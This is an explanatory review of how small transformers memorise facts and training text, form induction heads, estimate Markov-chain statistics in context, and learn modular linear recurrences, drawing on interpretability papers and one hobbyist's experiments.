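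F is the number of facts, kᵢ is the vector for a question (such as "France"), vᵢ is the vector for its answer ("Paris"), and q is the vector the MLP receives. K measures how similar q is to each stored question, after the MLP has multiplied together two random transformations of each vector. If q matches one question closely and the others only weakly, the sum points mostly towards the right answer. As the number of facts grows, the number of parameters this method needs grows no faster than the theoretical minimum, and the method's capacity is within a factor of 6 to 10 of that of trained MLPs. The guarantee is simplest when the question vectors point evenly in all directions. In the two-token task, pairs that share a token have similar vectors, which makes them harder to tell apart.

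The finding that memorisation relies mostly on the MLP also depends on the task. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, prove that a transformer with one attention layer and an MLP can store a set of facts in either part, as long as that part has enough parameters for the number of facts, up to logarithmic factors. Their proof concerns a different recall task and shows that suitable weights exist, whereas the experiments above measured trained models.

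### How much a network can hold

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured capacity by training networks of up to 20 million parameters on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so describing one without the network takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A network that has memorised a sequence gives it a high probability, so someone with access to the network could describe the sequence in fewer bits. The amount memorised is the total number of bits saved across all the sequences.

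As the dataset grew, this amount rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a network with a million parameters can hold about 5,100 such sequences. Increasing the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so the networks used very little of the extra precision for storage. Morris and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, because training may not find the best weights.

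Other estimates of capacity vary widely. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.78 bits per parameter on random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested adapters (small sets of extra weights added to a pretrained model) and measured at least 2 bits per parameter on one model. No single figure seems to apply to all transformers, though several studies found that capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

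In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, the width needed for perfect memorisation grew only with the logarithm of the number of items over the range tested. In the two-token experiments, by contrast, it grew roughly with the square root. Logarithmic growth can't continue indefinitely unless another part of the network grows too, since a fixed number of parameters can hold only a limited number of bits.

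The adapter experiments also show what happens when a model trained on text has to memorise random tokens. Before the adapter was trained, Qwen2.5-0.5B needed an average of 1,068 bits to encode a random sequence, compared with 704 for uniform guessing, because it gave higher probability to tokens that would be likely in ordinary text. Training the adapter on the largest dataset lowered the average to about 840 bits for random sequences it had never seen. Its predictions were becoming more uniform, but it hadn't yet memorised any sequence well enough to get below 704 bits.

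For text, Morris and colleagues separate unintended memorisation, the information a model stores about its particular training set, from generalisation, the information it stores about the process that produced the data. If a model correctly answers "What is 2¹⁰⁰?", the question may have been in its training data, or the model may have computed the answer. To estimate unintended memorisation, the researchers count only the bits a model saves compared with a reference model, usually a larger one trained on much more text.

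Models trained on web passages with all duplicates removed memorised the datasets that were small enough to fit within their capacity. Once a dataset exceeded that capacity, unintended memorisation fell and predictions on new text improved. One suggested explanation is that a model that runs out of room has to store what different passages have in common.

Large language models are far beyond this point. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and about 7 terabytes of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 3.6 gigabytes, roughly a two-thousandth of the text. The real ratio is less extreme because text can be compressed, and the estimate extrapolates from much smaller networks. Even so, such a model can memorise only a small part of its training text.

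### When a language model reproduces its training text

Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, studied that part in the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted a passage as memorised if a model, given 32 tokens from its training data, produced the next 32 exactly. They then divided the memorised passages into three groups:

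- **Recitation** covers passages with at least six duplicates in the training data, such as software licences and religious texts.
- **Reconstruction** covers passages that follow a simple template, either repeating or counting.
- **Recollection** covers everything else, mostly passages that the model saw only a few times.

Counting sequences therefore have their own category. One example from the paper is "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3", in which ordinary and hexadecimal numbers both rise by one each time. Any constant step qualifies, so a passage that continued 2, 4, 6, 8 would also count. Prashanth and colleagues argue that a model can complete such a passage from the template, even if the passage never appeared in training.

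The test uses only the passage, not the model's internals, so a model that had stored a common counting sequence word for word would still count as reconstructing it. Distinguishing memorisation from reconstruction would require a counting sequence that was not in the training data.

Recitation made up most of the memorised text at every model size. Recollection grew fastest, from 4.5% of memorised passages in the smallest model to 11.3% in the largest. The share of reconstruction barely changed, and Prashanth and colleagues interpret this as a sign that even the smallest models can continue these templates almost as well as the largest. In the 12-billion-parameter model, reconstruction suddenly increased about 86% of the way through training. The researchers suspect the model had learned more complex templates but did not investigate further.

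They also found that models were more likely to memorise a passage if its opening was unusual, except when the passage followed a template. They suggest that an unusual opening has led to only one continuation, so it identifies that continuation, much as the two input tokens do in the one-layer experiments. Once a passage had more than five duplicates, further repetition made little difference.

Experiments by Morris and colleagues support the idea that exact reproduction isn't always memorisation. When they trained models on enough text without duplicates, the models gave exact completions no more often for training passages than for unseen ones. However, recitation relies on duplicated text, which they had removed, so their result doesn't conflict with the large share of recitation that Prashanth and colleagues found.

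### Fixed lists inside text

Ordinary text also contains many fixed sequences, such as the months, the alphabet and famous quotations. A model has to store their order, just as it has to store K, Q, B, T. The contrast between lists and text is therefore arguably a contrast between different parts of text.

I think this is largely right, but the definitions above show how hard it is to separate memorising a list from continuing ordinary text. A calendar page that lists the months once is not a template for Prashanth and colleagues, because words pass their test only if they repeat. If the page were common enough, they would count it as recitation. Under the definition of Morris and colleagues, it would involve almost no unintended memorisation, because the reference model can also predict the months in order. Yet both models must have stored the order of the months in their weights.

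In a network trained only on the list of months, "March" always leads to "April". In ordinary text, "April" is likely after "January, February, March" but not after "The company opened its first shop in March". The stored order is useful only when the model recognises that the prompt is listing the months. The same applies to the alphabet, since the letter A in a sentence is usually a word.

Memorisation tasks let us measure how many facts fit into a given number of parameters, find which components hold them, and test whether we understand the storage well enough to build it ourselves. They can't show whether a network has learned a general rule, because with random labels there is no right answer for a pair it hasn't seen.

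We also learn little from list-memorising tasks about how a network uses context. Equal attention to both tokens was enough in the one-layer experiments, but it fails when the answer depends on the order of the numbers in the prompt. If a random block repeats, the next term after 7, 2, 9, 4, 7 is 2, and after 7, 9, 2, 4, 7 it is 9. Both prompts contain the same numbers and end in 7. A one-layer network with equal attention weights and no normalisation computes the same average for both, so it must give the same answer.

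## How does a transformer continue a pattern it has already seen in the prompt?

When a random block such as 7, 2, 9, 4 starts to repeat, the network has to find where the current token occurred before and copy the token that followed it. Elhage and colleagues found that small language models do this with two attention heads in different layers. The two heads form an induction circuit, and the second is called the induction head.

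### The circuit on A B C A

After A B C A, a model that expects the pattern to repeat should predict B.

In the first layer, a previous-token head adds a transformed copy of the preceding token to the residual stream at each position. This transformation lets later heads distinguish "preceded by A" from "is A". In *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, Wang and Sato (2025) write the transformed copy of A added at the next token, B, as Φ₁A, where Φ₁ is the head's output-value part.

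| Position | Token | Mark after the first layer | Match for the final A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | None | No |
| 2 | B | Preceded by A | Yes |
| 3 | C | Preceded by B | No |
| 4 | A | Preceded by C | No |

In the second layer, the induction head forms its query from the final A and compares it with the marks. Only position 2 matches, so the head copies the token there, B, and raises B's logit. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because the first head's output affects the second head's keys. The value the second head copies still comes from the token itself.

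If a match scores 5 and everything else scores 0, softmax puts about 98% of the attention on B. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens with a single match, the same scores would put only 13% there, because the 999 small weights add up. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built transformer constructions, shows that if the best position's score leads all others by a gap γ in a prompt of n tokens, the attention weights differ from perfectly sharp ones by at most 2n·e^(−γ) in total. To keep attention equally sharp, the gap therefore has to grow with the logarithm of the prompt's length.

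Elhage and colleagues tested their account on a two-layer model trained on ordinary text. They gave it a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so knowing which words usually follow each other would not help. The induction heads still attended to the token after the current token's previous occurrence. The researchers also examined the weights. If the account is right, the matching part should score each token highest against itself, and the copying part should raise the logit of whatever token the head attends to. They summarised both properties using eigenvalues, which are positive when a combination of tokens reinforces itself. All the induction heads scored near the maximum on both, though the researchers say this statistic is an imperfect measure of copying.

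If the current token has not occurred before, these heads attend to a special token at the start of the prompt and add almost nothing.

An ablation in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) supports the division of labour between the layers. The paper's networks reached 99.99% accuracy on an in-context learning task. Removing the first-layer heads' direct contribution to the output, while keeping the second layer's attention patterns and values from the intact run, lowered accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. By the end of training, the first-layer heads therefore mattered almost entirely through what they supplied to the second layer.

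The previous-token head also depends on how the network represents position. Wang and Sato compare vectors for absolute positions (first, second, third) with vectors for relative ones (one back, two back). In a simplified model of training, the score that sends attention from position t to position t − 1 shrinks in proportion to 1/t when positions are absolute, so the circuit can miss patterns late in a long prompt. With relative positions, the score is the same at every position. But the relative version learns to look back separately for each token in the training data, so it fails on tokens absent from that data, while the absolute version can still work on them.

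### Why one standard layer is not enough

With a single layer, a head at the final A can easily attend to the earlier A, but copying from there gives A again. The head needs to attend to B instead. Before any attention has taken place, the vector there contains only B and its position, so it doesn't match a search for A.

One-layer models copy in a cruder way. Elhage and colleagues found that most heads in their one-layer models raise the probability of earlier tokens that could plausibly come next, based on the training text. Occasionally this looks like induction. After the fragment "R", for example, a head can attend back to the single token " Ralph" and predict "alph". This works because " Ralph" contains both the fragment and its continuation, whereas the A in our prompt doesn't contain the token that followed it.

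Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, study the task of naming the token that followed the current token's most recent earlier occurrence. They prove that for any one-layer transformer that always does this correctly, the number of heads times the numbers per vector times the bits of precision per number must grow at least in proportion to the prompt's length. A two-layer transformer can do the same task with a fixed number of heads, vectors of fixed size, and precision that grows only with the logarithm of the length.

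The proof uses the network to construct a message between two people, Alice and Bob. In the prompt 0, 1, ?, 0, 0, 1, ?, the even positions hold the data bits 1, 0 and 1. The odd positions before the end hold zeros, except for one question mark that points to the bit after it. The final question mark asks for that bit, so the answer is 0. Alice knows only the data bits, and Bob knows only where the pointer is. In a one-layer transformer, each position contributes separately to the weighted average at the last position, and its contribution depends only on its own token, its own position and the final token. Alice can therefore add up the contributions of all her bits and send Bob the totals, which take roughly h·m·p bits. Bob adds his own contributions and gets the network's answer. He could have pointed to any of Alice's bits, so her message must contain enough information to recover all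 of them. If there are k data bits, h·m·p must be at least k divided by some constant.

The proof allows any computation at the last position after attention, so adding a large MLP there doesn't help. The theorem doesn't rule out one-layer solutions for short prompts. A network with four heads, vectors of 32 numbers and 32-bit precision has h·m·p = 4,096, which is far larger than the length of a 24-letter prompt.

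*Birth of a Transformer* (2023) trained transformers on sequences in which some token pairs were common to the whole dataset and others were specific to one sequence. One-layer transformers couldn't reliably predict the sequence-specific pairs, but two-layer transformers learned to do so by developing an induction circuit.

*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each and no MLPs are enough to continue a repeated pattern. The first head uses only relative position, and the second uses only the similarity between tokens. A transformer without position vectors can also do this, but Wang and Sato's construction uses three layers.

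Smeared keys are a change to the architecture that lets a single layer perform induction. Each key becomes a mixture of the key at that position and the key one position back:

new keyⱼ = s·keyⱼ + (1 − s)·keyⱼ₋₁

Training sets the proportion s separately for each head. If s is close to zero, B's key is almost entirely A's key, so the final A matches it and copies B's unmixed value. The architecture thus performs the function of the previous-token head. Sanford and colleagues' argument no longer applies, because a data bit's key now depends on the token before it, which only Bob knows, so Alice can't add up her contributions alone.

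### Why copying cannot continue 2, 4, 6, 8

Given the prompt 2, 4, 6, the first layer marks the 4 as preceded by 2 and the 6 as preceded by 4. The induction head then looks for a position preceded by 6, but there is none. Attending to another position wouldn't help, because the answer, 8, isn't in the prompt, and an induction head can raise the logits only of tokens in the prompt or tokens with very similar vectors.

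The prompt 2, 4, 7, 2, 4 distinguishes copying from arithmetic. Copying gives 7, because 7 followed the earlier 4, while repeating the last difference gives 6. A long prompt can hide this distinction in tasks where numbers wrap around after a maximum. For example, with a step of 2 and only the numbers 0 to 4, the sequence runs 0, 2, 4, 1, 3, 0, and a network can get every later term right by copying.

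The same circuit would work on growing sequences if it matched differences instead of numbers. In 2, 3, 7, 8, 12, no number recurs, but the differences are 1, 4, 1, 4. The last difference is 4, an earlier 4 was followed by 1, and so the next term is 12 + 1 = 13. A network could do this in two layers:

1. Two heads in the first layer fetch the previous two numbers to each position.
2. An MLP computes the latest difference and the one before it. At the 8, these are 1 and 4.
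3. A head in the second layer matches the latest difference at the end of the prompt, 4, with the earlier difference stored at the 8, and copies the 1.
4. Another MLP adds the 1 to the 12.

Step 3 uses the attention pattern of ordinary induction, while steps 2 and 4 add arithmetic. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 doesn't require the search, because every difference is 2 and repeating the latest one is enough. If the experimenter supplies the differences as tokens (+2, +2, +2), the ordinary induction circuit can continue the sequence without arithmetic.

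### Four identical blocks of six letters

A hobbyist trained three small transformers to see what a second layer changes. One had a single standard layer, one had a single layer with smeared keys, and one had two standard layers. The networks had four heads per layer, vectors of 32 numbers and between 5,000 and 10,000 parameters in total, with no MLPs, biases or layer normalisation. Each training string was a random block of six letters repeated four times, such as ABCDEFABCDEFABCDEFABCDEF.

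The networks trained for 10,000 steps on 256 strings per step. That makes 2.56 million strings, less than 1% of the roughly 309 million possible blocks, so the networks couldn't succeed by memorising blocks.

| Test | One layer, smeared keys | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings of the training kind | 1.24 | 1.40 |
| Blocks of doubled letters, such as AABBCC | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| Two different blocks, then the first one twice | 0.99 | 0.73 |
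| Two different blocks, then the second one twice | 0.73 | 6.42 |

The figures are average losses in nats. In the last two rows, they cover only the final 12 letters.

Even a perfect model has some loss on the random strings because it cannot predict the first block, where the loss averages at least ln 26, or 3.26 nats, per letter. If the average covers all 24 letters, the lowest possible loss is 6 × 3.26 / 24 = 0.81. If the first letter is given and only the other 23 count, it is 5 × 3.26 / 23 = 0.71. Both networks' losses are well above either figure, so neither network solved the task fully. If all the excess loss came from the 18 predictable letters, the smeared-key network would typically give the right letter a probability of 0.51 to 0.57, and the two-layer network 0.41 to 0.46.

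A transformer can solve the task without induction. Every block has six letters, so the next letter is always the one five places back from the current one, and a head that attended to that position would get every repeated letter right. It would do better than an induction head that matches only one letter, because about 46% of random blocks contain some letter twice, and then the current letter can have two different successors.

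The hobbyist worked out what each part did from the attention patterns and from Elhage and colleagues' eigenvalue test, where a value near +1 means copying and a value near −1 means suppression. In all three networks, the direct path from embedding to logits scored close to −1, so it lowered the probability of the current letter appearing again. Two of the four heads in the smeared-key network and all the first-layer heads in the two-layer network suppressed the last few letters.

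Elimination seems to me the more likely explanation for the direct path. After the first block, the last six letters are always a complete copy of the block, and the next letter is the oldest of the six. A network that raises all six and then suppresses the five most recent is left with the right answer. The post's explanation is that a letter follows itself only one time in 26, but every other letter follows it just as rarely, so this can't be the whole reason.

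This strategy should fail when a block contains the same letter twice, because suppressing one copy suppresses the other. The hobbyist predicted this from the weights, and both networks did perform poorly on such blocks, with a loss of 2.31. These blocks are valid training strings, but only about one string in 17,600 is of this kind, so they barely affect the average loss.

The last two rows of the table come from strings unlike any in training. Each began with two different blocks, such as XYZRST and ABCDEF, and then repeated one of them twice. The smeared-key network did slightly better when the second block repeated, while the two-layer network did much better when the first did. The two networks had therefore learned different procedures, despite having similar test losses.

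An ordinary induction circuit would do well on both strings. Using only the preceding letter, the circuit can predict 11 of the last 12 letters when the second block repeats and 10 of the 12 when the first block repeats. The two-layer network's loss of 6.42 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 600 for the correct letter, far worse than guessing. The network has the two layers that induction needs, but it evidently wasn't relying on the ordinary circuit. It may have copied from the opening positions, which always contain the right letter in training, while suppressing recent letters.

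The smeared-key network is closer to real induction. The post describes two of its heads as copying the letter five places back. If the network had done only that, it would have done no better than chance on the first six letters when the first block returned, and its loss over all 12 letters would have been at least 1.6. Its loss was actually 0.99, so it must also have used the letters themselves.

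These results all come from one post by someone about two months into the hobby, who reports a single loss for each network and test. The author is less confident about the two-layer network than about the others, and calls the closing thoughts on larger models only slightly better than a random guess. Training on blocks of varying length would be a useful follow-up, because the network could no longer find the answer by looking back a fixed distance.

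### Counting instead of copying

In all the examples so far, each token has one correct successor, at least within its block. In the prompt A B A B A B A C A, however, A has been followed by both B and C, so the network needs a rule for choosing between them. The Transformer Cookbook gives constructions for two such rules. One copies the most recent successor, C, and the other copies the most frequent, B.

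A third possibility is to turn the counts into probabilities. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained transformers on a task that rewards this. They generated each sequence from a Markov chain, a process in which the current symbol determines the probabilities of the next one. Each sequence had its own randomly drawn probabilities, so the network had to estimate them from the prompt. The chains mostly used two or three distinct symbols.

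If all tables are equally likely beforehand, the best estimate of the probability that symbol j follows symbol i is

(cᵢⱼ + 1) / (Nᵢ + k),

where cᵢⱼ is how often j has followed i so far, Nᵢ is how often anything has followed i, and k is the number of symbols. In the prompt above, A has been followed by B three times, by C once and by A never. The estimates are 4/7 for B, 2/7 for C and 1/7 for A. The added 1 keeps the estimate for A above zero, since four observations can't show that A never follows itself. With no observations at all, each symbol gets 1/k.

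With only a small change, the induction circuit can count how often each symbol has followed the current one. The first layer still marks each position with the preceding symbol, but the second-layer head spreads its attention evenly over all the positions preceded by an A. Three of the four hold a B and one holds a C, so the average of the copied values is 3/4 B and 1/4 C. Edelman and colleagues call such a head a statistical induction head. The output should be the logarithms of these frequencies, because softmax takes logits as input, but they report that a straight-line approximation gets close to the best possible loss.

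The trained two-layer networks also came close to that loss, after a long stage in which they used only how common each symbol was in the prompt. By the end of training, the first layer attended to the previous symbol, and the second layer attended to the symbols that had followed earlier copies of the current one. One-layer networks never found this solution. When the next symbol depended on the last two, networks with three heads per layer approached the optimum, while networks with one head did no better than predicting from the last symbol alone.

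*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that this experiment assumed unlimited training data and did not test how robust the network is to changes in how the tables are drawn. Robustness matters because adding 1 to each count is right only for tables drawn evenly. If nearly every symbol had a fixed successor, a network that had learned to add 1 would give that successor too low a probability. For example, after seeing A followed by B four times in a three-symbol chain, it would give B a probability of only 5/7.

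The construction by Edelman and colleagues gives plain frequencies and doesn't explain where the added 1 could come from. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, offer an answer, along with an account of what happens when attention isn't perfectly sharp. They study chains in which the next token depends on the last k tokens. (Their k is the length of this context, whereas above it was the number of symbols.) In their construction, k heads in the first layer copy the k preceding tokens to each position, and one head in the second layer compares those tokens with the last k tokens of the prompt. The probability of a next token m is

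(e^κ/V + Σ e^(β_M)·N_M(m)) / (e^κ + Σ e^(β_M)·N_M).

Here V is the size of the vocabulary, and M is the set of places where an earlier context agrees with the current one. N_M is the number of earlier contexts that agree in exactly those places, and N_M(m) is the number of those contexts followed by m. β_M is the total strength the head gives to those matches, and κ is the strength of its attention to a start token.

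Suppose k = 2, each matching place has strength 2, and there is no start token. An earlier context has a weight of e⁴, or about 55, if it matches in both places, about 7.4 if it matches in one, and 1 if it matches in neither. If the prompt contains one full match followed by C, three half matches each followed by D, and ten mismatches each followed by E, the estimates are 0.63 for C, 0.26 for D and 0.12 for E. With a strength of 10 for each place, C would get over 0.999, almost the same as if only full matches counted.

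Softer attention is useful when full matches are rare and similar contexts tend to have similar successors. Statistical language models long used a comparable method, Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, which mixes estimates from longer and shorter contexts. If the contexts are unrelated, partial matches carry no information and mixing them in makes predictions worse.

The start token supplies the added 1. When the second head attends to it, the head copies an equal amount of every token. Take k = 1, and assume that β is large enough for mismatches to be negligible. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by e^β then gives

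(N(m) + e^(κ−β)/V) / (N + e^(κ−β)).

If training sets κ = β + ln V, this becomes (N(m) + 1)/(N + V), the rule that Edelman and colleagues derived. The start token can therefore hold the network's default prediction. This is the token that the heads studied by Elhage and colleagues attended to when there was no match.

D'Angelo and colleagues report that trained transformers, including standard ones, developed the predicted attention patterns. The networks matched the best possible predictor when given a start token and unrelated contexts. They combined both kinds of smoothing when related contexts had similar successors. The networks used only soft matching when there was no start token.

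Their construction uses one first-layer head for each token of context, but fewer may be enough. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) recounts an argument that shallow transformers need heads in proportion to the context length, and a result that three layers with one head each are enough for any length. The paper itself proves that two layers are enough for any length. Edelman and colleagues' single-head networks show that training may not find such weights.

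A model trained on text also learns which tokens usually follow each other, and the prompt can contradict this. Wang and Sato analyse a two-layer transformer in which an induction head copies from the prompt and an MLP stores the pair frequencies from training. Each token's logit is the head's contribution plus the logarithm of how often that token followed the current one in training. Suppose u followed q half the time in training and v followed it 1% of the time, but the prompt contains q followed by v. The stored frequencies make u's logit higher than v's by ln 50, or about 3.9. In the basic construction, the head adds at most 1 for a single earlier occurrence, so the model still predicts u. If the head's output is five times as strong and its attention is sharp enough, the model predicts v.

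## How does a small transformer infer a numerical rule it has not been told?

An induction circuit can only repeat tokens that the prompt already contains. When the next term is new, the network has to infer the rule from the earlier terms. Several experiments study this with the recurrence from the fourth family of tasks, xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + c (mod m), with multiplier a, increment c and modulus m.

### How many terms the rule requires

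As in the earlier example with m = 11, subtracting neighbouring terms cancels c, so each difference equals the previous one multiplied by a, modulo m. If m is 16 and the sequence starts 1, 8, 11, the differences are 7 and 3, so 7a must leave remainder 3 when divided by 16. The inverse of 7 modulo 16 is 7, because 7 × 7 = 49 leaves remainder 1. Multiplying 3 by 7 gives 21, which leaves remainder 5, so a = 5 and c = 8 − 5 × 1 = 3. The next term is 10, the remainder of 5 × 11 + 3 = 58.

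If the first difference shares a factor with m, it has no inverse modulo m, and more than one value of a fits. With m = 8, the terms 1, 3, 7 fit both a = 2, c = 1 and a = 6, c = 5, and both rules give 7 as the next term. If g is the largest common factor of m and the first difference, the possible values of a differ by multiples of m/g. Every later difference is a multiple of g, so all of these values give the same next term modulo m. Three terms therefore always determine the continuation if m is known, even when they don't determine a.

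The constant-step rule from earlier is the case a = 1.

If m is unknown too, a few more terms usually reveal it. Call three successive differences d₁, d₂ and d₃. Each is a times the previous one modulo m, so d₁d₃ − d₂² is a multiple of m. The sequence 3, 7, 4, 9, 8 has differences 4, −3, 5 and −1. The first three give 20 − 9 = 11, and the last three give 3 − 25 = −22. The largest common factor of 11 and 22 is 11, which is the modulus.

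A person working by hand can therefore predict these sequences after about three to five terms. Trained networks often need dozens or hundreds of terms, which suggests that they don't solve for a and c.

### A first estimate and a correction

*Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, an unreviewed preprint by Bhargav and Gu (2024), was an early attempt to find out what a network does instead. They left out the modulus, so their sequences were made of ordinary real numbers that could grow or shrink. Each term was a vector of 40 numbers, which they fed to the network directly rather than as tokens. All 40 followed recurrences with the same multiplier, between −2 and 2, but different increments. They rescaled each sequence so that its longest vector had a length between 1 and 2.

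The network had three layers with eight heads each. Its loss included only predictions from the fourth term onwards, because the fourth term is the first that can be determined from earlier ones. After training, the mean squared error was 0.0001, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.01 per number. For comparison, the numbers in the longest vector are typically between 0.16 and 0.32.

Bhargav and Gu describe a two-stage procedure. In the first layer, most heads attend to the previous term and add between 2.1 and 2.5 times that term to the current one. In the last layer, the heads attend to vectors that resemble the current vector and subtract them.

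For the prompt 2, 4, 6, the first stage gives roughly 6 + 2.3 × 4 = 15.2, almost twice the right answer of 8, so the second stage would have to subtract about 7.2. In the sequence 3, 4, 6, each term is double the last one minus 2. The first estimate is again 15.2 because the last two terms are the same, but the next term is 10, so the correction should be only 5.2. The account doesn't explain how subtracting similar vectors produces the right amount in each case. Bhargav and Gu's argument that the first estimate is reasonable applies mainly to sequences that alternate in sign. The network's large MLPs also contribute to the answer, but Bhargav and Gu did not work out how.

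Bhargav and Gu intervened on the network in two tests. In the first, they replaced the outputs of the middle layer's heads with averages, which raised the error from 0.0001 to 0.0002. They took this to mean that these heads matter comparatively little, although the error doubled. In the second, they replaced the query-key part of five last-layer heads with a matrix that scores vectors by similarity, and the error stayed at 0.0001. This is good causal evidence about what those heads attend to. The evidence for the first estimate, and for the idea that the subtraction corrects it, is correlational, since it comes from straight-line fits and from measuring how closely each head's output points towards the right answer. Bhargav and Gu present the whole account as a conjecture.

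### Looking back by powers of two

A modulus keeps the numbers within a fixed range, so each can have its own token. This version of the recurrence is called a linear congruential generator, and computers have long used it to produce numbers that look random. Tao and colleagues give the most detailed account of how a transformer predicts its output.

The test sequences all had full period, meaning that they run through all m numbers before repeating any. A sequence has full period when c shares no factor with m, every prime factor of m divides a − 1, and 4 divides a − 1 if 4 divides m. If m is 2,048, a constant step of 3 qualifies, but a step of 2 does not. The prompts were shorter than the period, so the networks could not get the next term by copying an entire earlier number. The full-period conditions also guarantee that the first difference has an inverse modulo m, so three terms are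 enough in principle to determine any test sequence with a known modulus.

The simplest experiments used the same modulus throughout. Tao and colleagues trained on 100,000 sequences and kept the test combinations of a and c out of the training data. For m = 2,048, a network with one layer and one head was enough. *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (Li and Zeng, 2025) proves that a network of this depth can generate such a sequence, but the proof builds a and c into the weights, whereas Tao and colleagues' network had to handle new combinations.

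The model's accuracy rose in steps along the prompt, at positions that are powers of two, such as the 64th and 128th. The earlier sequence, with m = 16, a = 5 and c = 3, is small enough to show why.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term | 1 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 12 | 15 | 14 | ? |
| In binary | 0001 | 1000 | 1011 | 1010 | 0101 | 1100 | 1111 | 1110 | ? |

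The last binary digit alternates between 1 and 0. The last two digits repeat every four terms, in the order 01, 00, 11, 10, and the last three repeat every eight. These periods are the same in any full-period sequence whose modulus is a power of two, whatever a and c are.

To predict the ninth term, a network can therefore look back eight places, find 0001, and copy the last three digits. The answer must then be 0001 (1) or 1001 (9). Since 1 has already appeared and no number recurs until all 16 have been used, it must be 9.

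Skipping terms also makes the rest of the problem easier. Every fourth term of this sequence is 1, 5, 9, 13, which has a constant step of 4. In general, taking every r-th term gives another recurrence of the same form:

xₜ₊ᵣ = aʳ·xₜ + c(1 + a + … + aʳ⁻¹) (mod m).

If r is a power of two, the lowest digits of the new sequence never change, and the higher ones repeat sooner than before. With m = 2,048, the model can copy the lowest seven of the eleven binary digits from the term 128 places back. The other four are harder to infer, because the skip needed to make the step exactly constant can be as long as 512 terms.

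This method recovers few digits from a short prompt. After three terms, the longest available power-of-two skip is two places, which gives only one of the eleven digits. So a network that predicts the generator well after a hundred terms could fail on a prompt as short as 3, 6, 9.

Tao and colleagues found several signs that their network works this way. Its accuracy on each binary digit jumped at the positions where this method would produce a jump. Its embeddings separated odd from even numbers along one direction and grouped numbers by their remainder modulo 4 along two others. Numbers that shared more final binary digits had more similar embeddings. This is quite different from the evenly spaced line that suits a constant step without wrapping. When predicting a term, the head attended most strongly to the position that preceded it by the largest possible power of two, and next most strongly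 to the position half as far back.

The accuracies describe only behaviour, and the other observations are correlational. The causal evidence comes from masking. When the researchers let the head attend only to the highest-scoring position, the network could still copy the lowest digits but could no longer predict the higher ones. Allowing the top two positions improved the copying, but predictions of the higher digits were still poor. The network must therefore get the higher digits from the many positions it attends to only weakly.

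It is less certain how the MLP turns this information into the higher digits. Each neuron the researchers plotted activated for target numbers at regular intervals, and different neurons' contributions overlapped at the right answer. They examined selected neurons on a single generator, so this describes what the MLP does in one case.

The idea extends to a modulus with several prime factors. For example, 7 is the only number below 12 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4 and remainder 1 when divided by 3. In a full-period sequence, the first remainder repeats every four terms and the second every three, so a network can look back a different distance to find each. Tao and colleagues found similar results for a modulus of 7,776, which is 2⁵ × 3⁵.

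### When the modulus is unfamiliar too

A network trained on many moduli can't use one set of remainders for all of them, because the useful remainders depend on the modulus. In this harder setting, networks with fewer than three layers did badly, and going from one head per layer to two greatly improved performance. It isn't clear whether shallower networks can't represent a solution or training just doesn't find one.

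Tao and colleagues analyzed a four-layer network. They trained it on 128 moduli of up to 2,457, with 128 multipliers and 128 increments for each, and tested it on the moduli 1,800, 2,048 and 2,352, which were not used in training. They propose that it computes several kinds of remainder at once, estimates the modulus from the largest number in the prompt, and then uses the remainders that suit that modulus.

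In the first layer, one head grouped numbers by their remainder modulo 14, another modulo 4 and another modulo 3. To test whether these groupings mattered, the researchers replaced each head's output with a single average value, and the results give causal evidence that the heads specialise. When the modulus was 2,352, which is 2⁴ × 3 × 7², removing the modulo-14 head destroyed the network's ability to predict the digits based on 7. Accuracy on the digits based on 2 and 3 fell but stayed above chance. When the modulus was 2,048, a power of two, removing the modulo-4 head ruined the predictions for every digit, while removing the modulo-3 head improved them for a few digits at certain positions.

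Another first-layer head attended to the largest numbers so far in the sequence. With a modulus of 2,048, its output was closest to the embedding of 2,033. The researchers ran the network on a sequence with the same multiplier, increment and starting value but a modulus of 1,024, and inserted this head's output into the original run. The network then often predicted numbers below 1,024. Swapping in other heads' outputs sometimes disrupted the predictions but never had this effect. This evidence is also causal, and it shows that the head passes on an estimate of the modulus. The estimate is less precise than the exact value a person could compute from five terms.

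Every later calculation depends on the modulus, so an error of 15 matters. Tao and colleagues offer a hypothesis for how the network could correct it. If copying works for the five lowest binary digits, the modulus is a multiple of 32, and the multiple nearest to the estimate of 2,033 is 2,048. Their evidence for the last stage is only correlational. One head in a later layer attended to positions a multiple of 4 steps back when the modulus was 2,048, and a multiple of 14 steps back when it was 2,352. They say that the detailed mechanism for the higher digits remains unclear.

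### Moduli up to 2³²

Giving every number its own token becomes impractical at larger moduli, so Tao and colleagues split each number into base-256 digits, lowest first. For a fixed modulus of up to 2³², they trained a two-layer model on 1,024 multipliers combined with 1,024 increments. They tested it on other multipliers and increments, so memorizing individual generators would not have helped. At 2³², training covered roughly one in two trillion of the about 2⁶¹ full-period combinations.

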